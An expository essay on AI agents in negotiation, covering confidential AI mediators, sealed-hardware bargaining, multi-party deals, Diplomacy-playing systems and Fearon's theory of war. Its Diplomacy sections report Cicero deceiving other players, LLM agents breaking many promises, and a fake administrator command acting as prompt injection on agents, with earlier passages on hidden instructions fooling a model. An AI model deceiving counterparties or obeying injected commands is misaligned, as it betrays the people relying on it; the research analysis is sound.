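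For two firms under the same court, this is much simpler than exchanging source code. Firms without a common court could each leave a deposit of 3 with someone they both trust. Either arrangement requires an outsider who can recognise a breach and transfer the money. Readable programs are most useful when no such outsider exists, but then the parties also have no one to confirm that the published program is the one in use.

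## Neutral AI intermediaries and protected disclosure

An outsider can also help before the parties have an agreement to enforce. In the earlier sale, combining early delivery with payment on delivery raised the total gain from 40 to 49. But the parties have to reveal what they care about to find such trades, and whoever does so first risks being exploited, even though both sides share the gain.

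An AI intermediary that questions each side in private may find terms that benefit both, but only if both tell it the truth. For example, it could learn that early delivery is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, and propose early delivery without passing on either figure.

### Why confidentiality isn't enough

Suppose the seller, whose cost is 60, will name one final price. She knows only that the good is worth either 100 or 70 to the buyer, with equal probability. If she asks for 99, she sells half the time and gains 19.5 on average. If she asks for 69, she always sells but gains only 9. So she asks for 99, and no sale happens when the buyer's value is 70.

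Now suppose a mediator asks the buyer what the good is worth and tells the seller the answer. A buyer who values it at 100 will say 70, because the price would fall by 30 if the seller believed it. The seller expects this, so she ignores the message and still asks for 99. If the mediator instead passes nothing on, the buyer has no reason to lie, but the seller learns nothing.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved a general version of this for two countries that don't know each other's costs of war. If the mediator's only source of information is the parties themselves, it can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly, whatever its biases or procedure. A mediator can help if it brings information the parties lack. Fey and Ramsay's example is Robert Gates, who used US intelligence and war games in 1990 to show India and Pakistan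 what a war would do to them.

Mediation can help more when a party's secret concerns something that also affects the other side. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a dispute in which each party is either strong or weak and only it knows which. A strong party would gain more by fighting a weak one than by accepting half of what they are disputing. The mediator hears both in confidence and sometimes proposes an equal split even when only one is strong. The strong party can't tell from this offer that its opponent is weak, so it accepts. A weak party therefore loses less by admitting weakness than it would in direct talks. Bluffing is also risky, because the mediator sometimes walks out when both claim to be strong.

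By this reasoning, a confidential mediator should be more useful in a lawsuit, where each side has private evidence about who would win, than in haggling over a price. The mediator also has to commit to letting talks fail. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment, mediation may do no better than direct talks. Software could make the commitment more believable if both sides can check the rule it follows.

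The parties may also not know what a settlement is worth to them, though the private-information theorem assumes they do. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets privately and repeatedly with each party to help it gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. In the model, these meetings always allow an efficient settlement, while a static procedure doesn't.

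### Improving a deal after signing it

Honesty can also be safer after the parties have reached an agreement. In 1985 Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation research, proposed the "post-settlement settlement", in which a third party talks privately to each side after they have agreed and suggests a replacement contract. The original contract stands unless both sides accept the new one.

Suppose the parties have agreed on 80 with standard terms, which gives each a gain of 20. The buyer then tells the go-between that early delivery is worth 8. Before the agreement, this admission might have raised the price. Now the worst the seller can do is reject the replacement agreement, which leaves the buyer with the 20 it already has. The buyer still has some reason to understate the figure, because the parties have to divide the new gains. But those gains are only 9, and the parties have already divided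 the original 40.

Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Bidders asked before the auction recommended that location 42% of the time, while winning suppliers asked once the price was fixed recommended it 94% of the time.

Earlier software for reopening deals had little success. In one study of a system called Inspire, 163 pairs had signed deals that left possible gains unclaimed, and only 21 of those pairs improved their deals. Such systems based their suggestions on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, which might have changed since. The parties also had to bargain with each other again, which some disliked.

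An LLM can avoid both problems by interviewing people after the deal and drafting the new contract itself. Yang and Nyarko tested this in their experiment on the sale of a web domain, run with 344 people in January 2026 and published that December. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side separately for three minutes. It received the agreement and the chat but not the participants' confidential instructions, which they could choose to share. A second step combined the two interviews into a proposal.

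In 65 of the 75 pairs who received a proposal (87%), both people accepted it. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals. Nearly all of them added terms on when to close and how to pay, and most specified who would handle the transfer and its fees. Only 12 of these pairs had included anything besides a price in their own agreement, and those clauses mostly restated the price or who would own the domain.

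People in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at an average of 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in a control group that kept its original deals. The treatment group also considered its agreements fairer, but not clearer or easier to carry out.

Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction and acceptance rather than the gains themselves, and no one had to carry out the contract, so it is harder to say how much the new terms were worth. The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention or from hearing the proposal described as good for both sides. The stakes were also modest, with a bonus of at most $3.

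Participants in the treatment group also knew in advance that an AI would look for improvements, which could change how people bargain in the first stage. A negotiator who expects a second stage might fight harder over the price and hold back easy concessions to trade later. There is no clear sign that this happened, since the treatment group's first agreements contained extra terms at least as often as the control group's. However, experienced firms that used the procedure every week might learn to do it.

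All of the negotiators in the experiment were people, so the results don't show how well AI agents would share information with an intermediary while hiding it from the other side. An AI negotiator would also need a mandate that allows it to do this.

### Mediating disputes and opinions

A mediator that knows both sides' priorities may still fail to settle a live dispute. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* reports an experiment in which 164 people each played a seller arguing with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. The mediator was shown how each side had ranked the issues, so neither side had to disclose its priorities. The AI mediator, built on GPT-5 models, suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for untrained human mediators. Where the two sides' priorities differed most, the AI seemed to help them gain more than the human mediators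 did, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Talks still failed 47% of the time with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, and these differences could be due to chance.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known earlier test of a confidential AI go-between, a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. In groups of about five, people in the UK privately wrote their opinions on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. Members ranked these drafts and criticised the winner in private, and the system then revised it.

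The experiments involved 5,734 people. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were also participants, with some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Discussion through the machine also brought groups closer together. In one set, the share of groups entirely on one side of an issue rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read each other's opinions, agreement didn't increase.

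The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, although people with those opinions made up 29% of their groups on average.

But these participants had little reason to lie, because they lost nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, and the statement bound no one. A firm, by contrast, may get a better contract by misstating its priorities. The Habermas Machine is therefore better evidence that an LLM can combine private views than that people will reveal them when money is at stake.

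### One agent for everyone

A more radical option is to have one agent act for all the parties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with giving each user a separate agent, in 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource. The separate agents could message each other. The table shows how much of the best achievable group result each arrangement reached in three of the four settings.

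| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test and release code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents.

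Conflicting interests explain only part of this. In the computing task, many agents in large teams never acted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the food and travel task, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read the message before it paid.

Simple changes recovered much of the loss. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran those cases without this change. At the clinic, stricter instructions on booking urgent patients raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score to 95%, above the single agent's. However, this comparison favours the teams because the single agent ran without those instructions.

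The single agent also had advantages that a commercial go-between would lack. It received every user's request directly, and the users didn't have the reasons that rival firms have to distort their requests. It could also act without anyone's consent, whereas each party in Yang and Nyarko's design could veto the change. The group's total could therefore rise while one user lost out. Colleagues who share a computing budget may accept an agent with that much authority, but a buyer and a seller probably won't.

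### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

Some secrets are too valuable to tell even a trusted go-between. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but after seeing it may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose to solve it with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that hides the program and data inside it even from the machine's owner. The negotiation would go as follows:

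1. The inventor and the investor each load an AI agent into the sealed environment, and the investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses or time runs out, it deletes everything, and neither principal sees what the agents said.

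Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the investor could take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor reveals nothing and makes 40. Inside the sealed environment, the agents can agree on a price of 70, which splits the extra 60 equally. The inventor makes 30 more than by working alone, and the investor keeps 30.

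A mathematical proof can show that the invention has some property without revealing how it works, but the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and then discovers that the "machine" is an elephant. An agent that sees the invention itself can notice important facts the buyer didn't ask about.

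This works because the investor's agent can examine the invention, which isn't possible for every secret. The model assumes that both sides know the inventor could make 40 alone. If the inventor could convince the investor that the figure was 60, the price would rise to 80. Sealed hardware protects a false claim about a reservation value as well as a true one, so the private-information theorem still applies to facts that no one can check.

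The result can also reveal private information. If the agents always set the price halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, a seller with a cost of 60 who gets a price of 80 can work out that the buyer's limit was 100, which matters if the two will deal again.

The agents' mistakes are less of a threat, at least in theory. Stephenson and colleagues show that a budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, while the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. But the agents also have to recognise when it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to sell an invention and scored how much they revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

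| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.30 |
| The environment is sealed, with no check available | 0.45 |
| The environment is sealed, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| The environment is sealed, but a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded when the check failed, but their responses varied widely when it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 with the unchecked claim to 0.64 with a passed check, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The agents also revealed more when simply told that the environment was secure, a claim a dishonest counterpart could easily make. It would be safer if ordinary software verified the hardware before giving the agent the secret, and if the instructions stated plainly what the agent may then reveal.

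### A neutral model that forgets

The sealed environment could contain one neutral model instead of two agents. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the parties agree beforehand on the model, its prompt, what they may submit and what it may answer. In the sale, each side could submit its limit, and the model could answer only "deal possible" or "no deal possible".

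Conventional cryptography can already compare two numbers without revealing them. A model would be useful for tasks that no one can write as a formula, such as comparing two long lists of business priorities. But the parties would have to rely on a judgement that the model and its environment are good enough, instead of a mathematical proof of privacy and correctness.

Shumailov and colleagues set out three requirements. The model must keep nothing from one use to the next. The parties must be able to verify that information flows only where they agreed, and that the right model and prompt are running. The model must be competent and trustworthy enough for the task. They acknowledged in 2025 that existing technology met these requirements only partly. The Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, for instance, had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing stayed in memory, so operators had to isolate them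 and switch them off and on. Full verification requires the parties to see the code and the model, but a party with a copy of the model can search for as long as it likes for inputs that fool it, perhaps an instruction hidden in its own confidential submission.

Even an honest yes-or-no answer reveals a little. A seller who could rerun the test with different false limits would need only seven answers to find a buyer's limit between 1 and 100. The parties therefore also have to restrict how often each side can run the test.

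The three designs require different kinds of trust:

| Design | Where the secrets go | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews (Yang and Nyarko) | To the provider's model | The provider's discretion, and the model's neutrality and skill |
| Two agents in sealed hardware (Stephenson and colleagues) | To both agents, inside the hardware | The hardware, the program that releases or deletes the results, and each side's own agent |
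| One neutral model in a sealed environment (Shumailov and colleagues) | To the model, inside the environment | The environment, the agreed rules, and the model's neutrality and skill |

Hardware makers and operators can be dishonest too. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among providers so that a thief would need several of them to collude. This protects an invention only if the colluders expect to lose more from getting caught than they would gain from the theft. The inventor should reveal only part of a more valuable invention.

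### Who controls the intermediary

Whoever supplies the intermediary gains some power over the deal, even if both sides can refuse its proposals. Suppose again that the parties have agreed on a price of 80 with standard terms, and the intermediary proposes early delivery and payment on delivery. The seller is better off at any price above 77, and the buyer at any price below 86. If the buyer is a large retailer that supplies the intermediary, the intermediary could propose 78 every time. The seller would gain 1 and the retailer 8. The seller would have good reason to accept, and might never learn how much the retailer gained.

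Sealed hardware can confirm which model is running, but not that the model is fair. A better safeguard is to let the model look for improvements to the agreement and have a short published program divide the gains equally. The program would still depend on what each side says the changes are worth, so it would restrain the intermediary but wouldn't stop the parties from misstating those values.

The Habermas Machine separates these tasks similarly. A language model writes the statements, and a fixed voting rule chooses among them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on the system, argues that an explicit rule makes it easier to see and adjust how much weight each person gets. Adding up how strongly people feel may reward those who exaggerate, which is a reason to use rankings. But the predicted votes may be less accurate for people who express themselves poorly or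 write in non-standard English. A go-between for firms could likewise unintentionally serve the more articulate side better.

The law could require the provider to be loyal to both parties, as Yang and Nyarko's term "information fiduciary" implies. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't be loyal both to its users and to shareholders who profit at the users' expense. Andrew Tuch, another legal scholar, replies that the law already governs many people who owe duties to more than one party. Yang and Nyarko add that the objection is weaker for their system because it serves two people in one transaction and doesn't sell the information it obtains.

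That defence works better in an experiment than in a business. A company that mediated thousands of contracts would learn what many suppliers will accept, and the suppliers' customers would pay well for this information. A model that retains nothing from each negotiation would reduce the danger, provided that the suppliers can verify this. Suppliers could also insist on choosing the intermediary jointly with the customer, but a small supplier that depends on one large customer may have to accept the customer's choice.

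## Bargaining among many parties and the game of Diplomacy

When two parties bargain, neither can make a deal without the other, but when there are three, two of them can often reach an agreement that leaves the third out. Each party then has to consider what the other two might offer each other, and even a deal that satisfies everyone can end if one party later gets a better offer.

### Why some group can always overturn the split

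Suppose firms A, B and C have 100 to divide, and any two of them can impose a division by majority vote. They begin with an equal split, but any firm can propose a new one at any time.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Everyone |
| A makes B an offer | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| C makes B a better one | 0 | 60 | 40 | B and C |
| A makes C a better one | 50 | 0 | 50 | A and C |
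| B makes A a better one | 60 | 40 | 0 | A and B |

The offers can go on forever. In any division, at least one firm gets something, and the other two can take it and share it between them. A division would be stable only if every pair of firms already had 100 between them. The three pairs would then add up to 300, which counts each firm twice, so the firms would need 150 in total when only 100 is available. Economists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no group can improve on. The core is empty here, so more skilful agents would only find the next offer faster, without reaching a stable division.

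A different voting rule can stop the cycle. If all three firms have to agree to any change, no pair can overturn a division, but a single firm can block the first agreement. If only A has a veto, the only division that no group can overturn gives A everything. For example, if B had 10, A and C could vote to split it between themselves.

Another solution is to make the first successful vote final. Suppose the firms pick a proposer at random in each round, and a gain in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same gain now. A firm that waits gets a third of the 100 on average, worth 30 today. The proposer therefore offers one firm 30, gives the other nothing and keeps 70. If the vote had to be unanimous, the proposer would have to offer both firms 30 and keep only 40.

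Penalties for breaking an agreement can also work, and they can be smaller when the agreement includes everyone. Two firms that abandon an equal three-way split gain 33.3 between them, so a penalty of 17 each is enough to deter them. But if A and B have agreed on 50 each, C gets nothing and could offer B almost 100, so the penalty for B would have to be about 50.

Even without such a rule, a firm may turn down a better offer because of what it expects to happen next. For example, B might refuse C's offer of 60 if it expects A to win C over afterwards and leave B with nothing.

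### Trading in groups of three

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared people with AI agents in a chip-trading game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. Three players each began with ten chips of two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns to propose nine trades in total. If both of the other players accepted a trade, the game picked one of them at random to trade with the proposer.

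The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of purpose-built Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent begins with a probability for every set of values the other players might place on the chips. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and after each response it rules out the values that don't fit. For example, if a player refuses five green chips for five red ones, the agent concludes that a red chip is worth at least $0.50 to that player.

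The Bayesian groups did best, capturing 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%. With three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% and people captured 59%.

People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. The language models offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often rejected their proposals, but the agents lost only a turn each time.

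When there are several possible partners, a player who accepts an offer quickly can miss a better one. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. The next proposal would have brought $2.00 for ten red chips, but the player had only one left. GPT-4o agents often missed better trades in this way.

Qian and colleagues never mixed the three types of player, so the results don't show how much a Bayesian agent would win from a generous language model. The Bayesian agents also had an unusual advantage, because they assumed the others would accept any profitable trade, and their opponents were programmed to do so. Both language models date from 2024. The game also left out the main difficulty of majority bargaining, since no two players could vote to take the third player's chips.

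### Why researchers use Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy does include this difficulty. Seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War. A player needs 18 of the map's 34 supply centres to win outright, and each centre lets its owner maintain one army or fleet. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province usually fails without support from another unit, which can belong to another player.

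Diplomacy's seven players talk in private before each turn, then write down orders that take effect simultaneously. Their promises aren't binding. A player needs allies to grow but can't win without eventually overtaking them. Seven players can form 21 pairs and 120 groups of two or more, so there is nearly always another alliance to consider.

Earlier AI successes came in games such as chess, Go and poker, where, unlike in Diplomacy, talking to the opponent has no value. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that the usual training method, in which a system plays against copies of itself, fails in Diplomacy because the system can develop habits that work among its copies but make no sense to human allies. The game is also practical to study because every promise concerns moves on a board, so researchers can compare what players said with what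 they did.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin, Brown and their colleagues at Meta built Cicero, which in 2022 became the first AI system to play the full game at a human level. Its language model was tiny by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and it did not decide what to do. A separate planning system did that, in a cycle that began again whenever Cicero sent or received a message:

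1. The planner predicted every player's next moves from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. It chose the moves that would serve Cicero best against those predictions.
3. It passed the language model a plan for Cicero and the player it was talking to, and the model wrote a message to fit.
4. Filters discarded messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

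Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, said Meta had designed it to "never intentionally backstab", according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed this. In another game, it went offline for ten minutes and said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

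Cicero's design helps explain how both descriptions could be partly true. Its messages were tied to the moves it was planning for the current turn. For later turns, the planner filled in what a human player would probably do, so a promise about next year did not reflect Cicero's own plan. The plan could also change after Cicero sent a message. The excuse about the phone call involved no moves, so it could not be checked against the plan. But Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea episode, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England.

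*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 later games in which people knew that some of their opponents were Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers' software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Even so, people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people. The lower rate of broken commitments is only weak evidence that Cicero was more trustworthy, because about half of the commitments the software flagged had not really been broken, and the software could detect a player's failure to make a specific promised move but not the betrayal of an alliance.

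The dispute over whether Cicero was deceptive is partly about definitions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, whatever its designers intended. In practice, an ally needs to know whether it can rely on a promise about a later turn, and Cicero had no mechanism for keeping such promises.

Cicero's ranking is also weaker evidence of negotiating skill than it appears. When Cicero tried to change a person's planned moves, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, while people succeeded with each other 21.1% of the time. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other with different kinds of messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of message added 0.2 compared with random ones, a difference that could be chance. Cicero seems to have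 won mainly because it chose better moves.

### Ordinary language models at the same board

Cicero needed training on tens of thousands of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents software that lets ordinary language models play without special training. The software turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and points out nearby threats. In the main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model.

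OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory. Kimi K2 scored 40.6 and the small Gemma 3 12B scored 29.4. Larger models generally did better, but the differences among the leaders were well within the margin of error.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify promises made by four of the models and check them against the next set of orders. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of promise:

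| Share of promises broken | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but incompetence could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a precise order, and the models often got such orders wrong. The game rejected 6% to 14% of all orders as invalid, and the count of broken promises included failures to act. The ally goes without support either way, but mistakes and betrayals need different remedies. Software could check that an order is valid and matches the promise before the agent submits it, which would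 prevent mistakes but not deliberate betrayals.

Alliances may also have restrained the strongest player. Other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew. When the researchers banned all messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3 had tended to avoid taking territory from its allies. If so, talking made o3 somewhat more cooperative, to its own disadvantage, although there were few games and other explanations are possible.

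In a separate experiment, Turkey faced six hostile powers, all played by Mistral Small, and had to win some of them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake command from an administrator shifted allegiances more than twice as much as the best ordinary tactic. This is a form of prompt injection, which also works in two-party sales. Under majority voting, an attacker may need to hijack only one agent to change which side has the majority.

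These models date from mid-2025. Newer models also bluff, at least in the two-player war game in *Age of LLM* (2026), whose players included GPT-5.5. Of the messages that losing players sent near the end of the game, 28% contained threats the sender could not carry out.

### How people and models talk to allies

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to label eight tactics in human players' messages from about 4,000 online games. The tactics included discussing specific moves, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that game year. Discussing specific moves was most strongly linked to these gains, followed by building rapport. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than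 losers who held the same number of centres.

This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player with a promising attack has more to discuss. A statistical model based on the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then had three small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 situations from the human games. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. One model, which its developers had trained to imitate a reasoning model, was the furthest from human style. Further training on messages from successful human players made all three write more like people, most clearly in rapport, compliments and apologies.

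Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games. They might not, since Cicero beat people even though it persuaded them only half as often as they persuaded each other. A more human style might matter more where allies can refuse to work with an agent they dislike and good tactics can't make up for losing them.

### Deals that have to be carried out

In Diplomacy, players choose whether to honour their agreements. By contrast, *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) describes a simulation in which the software carries out every valid deal. Six imaginary countries trade over five years and negotiate once a year about tariffs and shares of each other's imports. After two countries sign a deal, the software converts it into a fixed format and checks that the terms are possible. If they aren't, the deal has no effect.

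Even under a valid deal, customers receive only part of what they ordered if the exporter has promised more than it can produce. Deals also affect countries that had no say in them. Suppose a country buys 20% of its cobalt from B and 40% each from C and D, then promises B a 30% share. The software cuts C and D to 35% each. C and D then have a reason to make a better offer at the next year's talks, much as the excluded firm did in the division of 100.

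The simulation scores each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it obtained the supplies it needed. Kong, Yang and Hou compared five kinds of agent, three of them built on GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent | Proposals agreed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
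| TACTIC, the researchers' own agent | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC keeps a record of how past deals turned out, a profile of each opponent and a list of lessons. If a supplier delivers less than promised, TACTIC treats that supplier as less reliable and looks for another partner or product.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals. Their table only partly supports this, because both measures rank the five agents in the same order. The size of the gap in agreement rates can still mislead, since the plain language model reached agreement more than twice as often as the fixed rules but scored only about a fifth higher.

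The evidence on adaptation comes from a series of 20 games against the same type of opponent. TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version that kept no memory between games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, and that rise can't be due to learning from earlier games. The final gap of 8 points is therefore a better estimate of what adaptation adds than the full 15-point rise. TACTIC also lost less when the researchers disrupted trade. An energy crisis cut its score by 25%, compared with 42% for the plain language model.

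The same researchers designed both the simulation and the agent that did best in it, and they tested only one small model from 2024. They acknowledge that TACTIC's advantage may not carry over to simpler negotiations where feedback is immediate.

### What these games show about lasting agreements

Diplomacy rewards a well-timed betrayal more than most real settings do. In the monthly supply deal, a patient firm stayed honest because it risked losing later business. But a Diplomacy player who betrays an ally to take an eighteenth centre wins, and the game ends before anyone can punish the betrayal, so even a patient player does better by betraying. Fixed end dates, which researchers use to limit costs, create a similar temptation on the last turn.

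Diplomacy has a fixed number of supply centres, so one player's gain eventually comes at another's expense. In business, a supplier and a customer who fall out both lose future profits, and courts and deposits can protect their deal. Governments have fewer such protections, but they can still gain from trade for decades without any of them having to win.

Broken agreements are easier to identify in Diplomacy than in real life. Everyone sees every move at the end of the turn, and the rules make clear whether an attack took place. Parties to a real contract may argue for months over whether anyone broke it.

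A high rate of broken promises in Diplomacy is therefore poor evidence that an agent would break a commercial contract. A low rate would be more informative, because the agent would have kept its word despite strong reasons not to. Even then, the result might depend on the agent's instructions, as it did with the catering contracts.

TradeWar can't fill this gap, because its agents can't break a deal once the software has accepted it. A more useful test would let several agents sign agreements that they could break for a known penalty, in a setting where cooperation keeps producing gains. Researchers could then raise the penalty until the alliances held. In the division of 100, an agreement among all three firms needed a penalty of about 17 to hold, and a pact between two needed about 50, but no one has measured whether AI agents would respond to the difference.

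## What changes when the parties are states

Several things that help firms keep their agreements are weaker or missing between states. Usually no court can compel a government to comply. The balance of power can shift after the parties sign. Leaders need domestic approval for international agreements. Governments also pursue several goals that don't reduce to a single score, and some of their errors, such as starting a war, are irreversible. An AI negotiator could help by finding and drafting better terms, but it can't bind a future government.

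### Why states fight over things they could divide

The lack of a court doesn't by itself explain why states go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war harms both sides, there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. Both expect 40 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 40 and 60.

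Fearon offers three reasons why rational states might still fight: private information, commitment problems and issues that are hard to divide.

A state knows more than its rivals about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and it can gain by exaggerating both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct this by announcing that its forces were good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder.

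An AI system might reduce this uncertainty by estimating a rival's strength from satellite images, budgets and past wars. A confidential intermediary could also compare two governments' secret assessments without showing either government the other's. But a government could give the intermediary false figures, and records don't reliably show how much a leader is willing to lose. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Even a well-informed AI might therefore be poor at predicting which disputes will turn violent.

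Some disputes, such as which prince should take a throne, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three explanations, because states can usually compensate the loser, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. AI could be most useful here, since it can search far more combinations of terms than a team of diplomats. However, drawing lots settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result, which brings back the problem of commitment.

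### When power shifts after the agreement

Commitment problems arise even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose whichever state attacks first in the example wins 65% of the time. Each then expects 55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 55 to stay at peace, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. More often, the advantage of striking first narrows the range of stable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. An AI negotiator could look for terms that reduce this advantage, such as pulling troops back from a border.

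A change in the balance of power is harder to deal with. Suppose the disputed territory yields an income of 10 a year, and each year's income is valued today at 90% of the previous year's, so the territory is worth 100 today. War still costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory for good. State A has a 30% chance of winning this year, but it is rearming, and its chance will be 70% from next year.

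| Outcome | Value to A, the rising state | Value to B, the declining state |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 20 | 60 |
| A lasting split, with 30% for A and 70% for B | 30 | 70 |
| B gets all of this year's income, then A demands 80% | 72 | 28 |

Both states prefer the lasting split to war. But next year B could expect only 20 from fighting, so A will be able to demand 80% of the income. Even if A gives up everything this year, B ends up with 28, so B attacks now. In Fearon's account, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade later.

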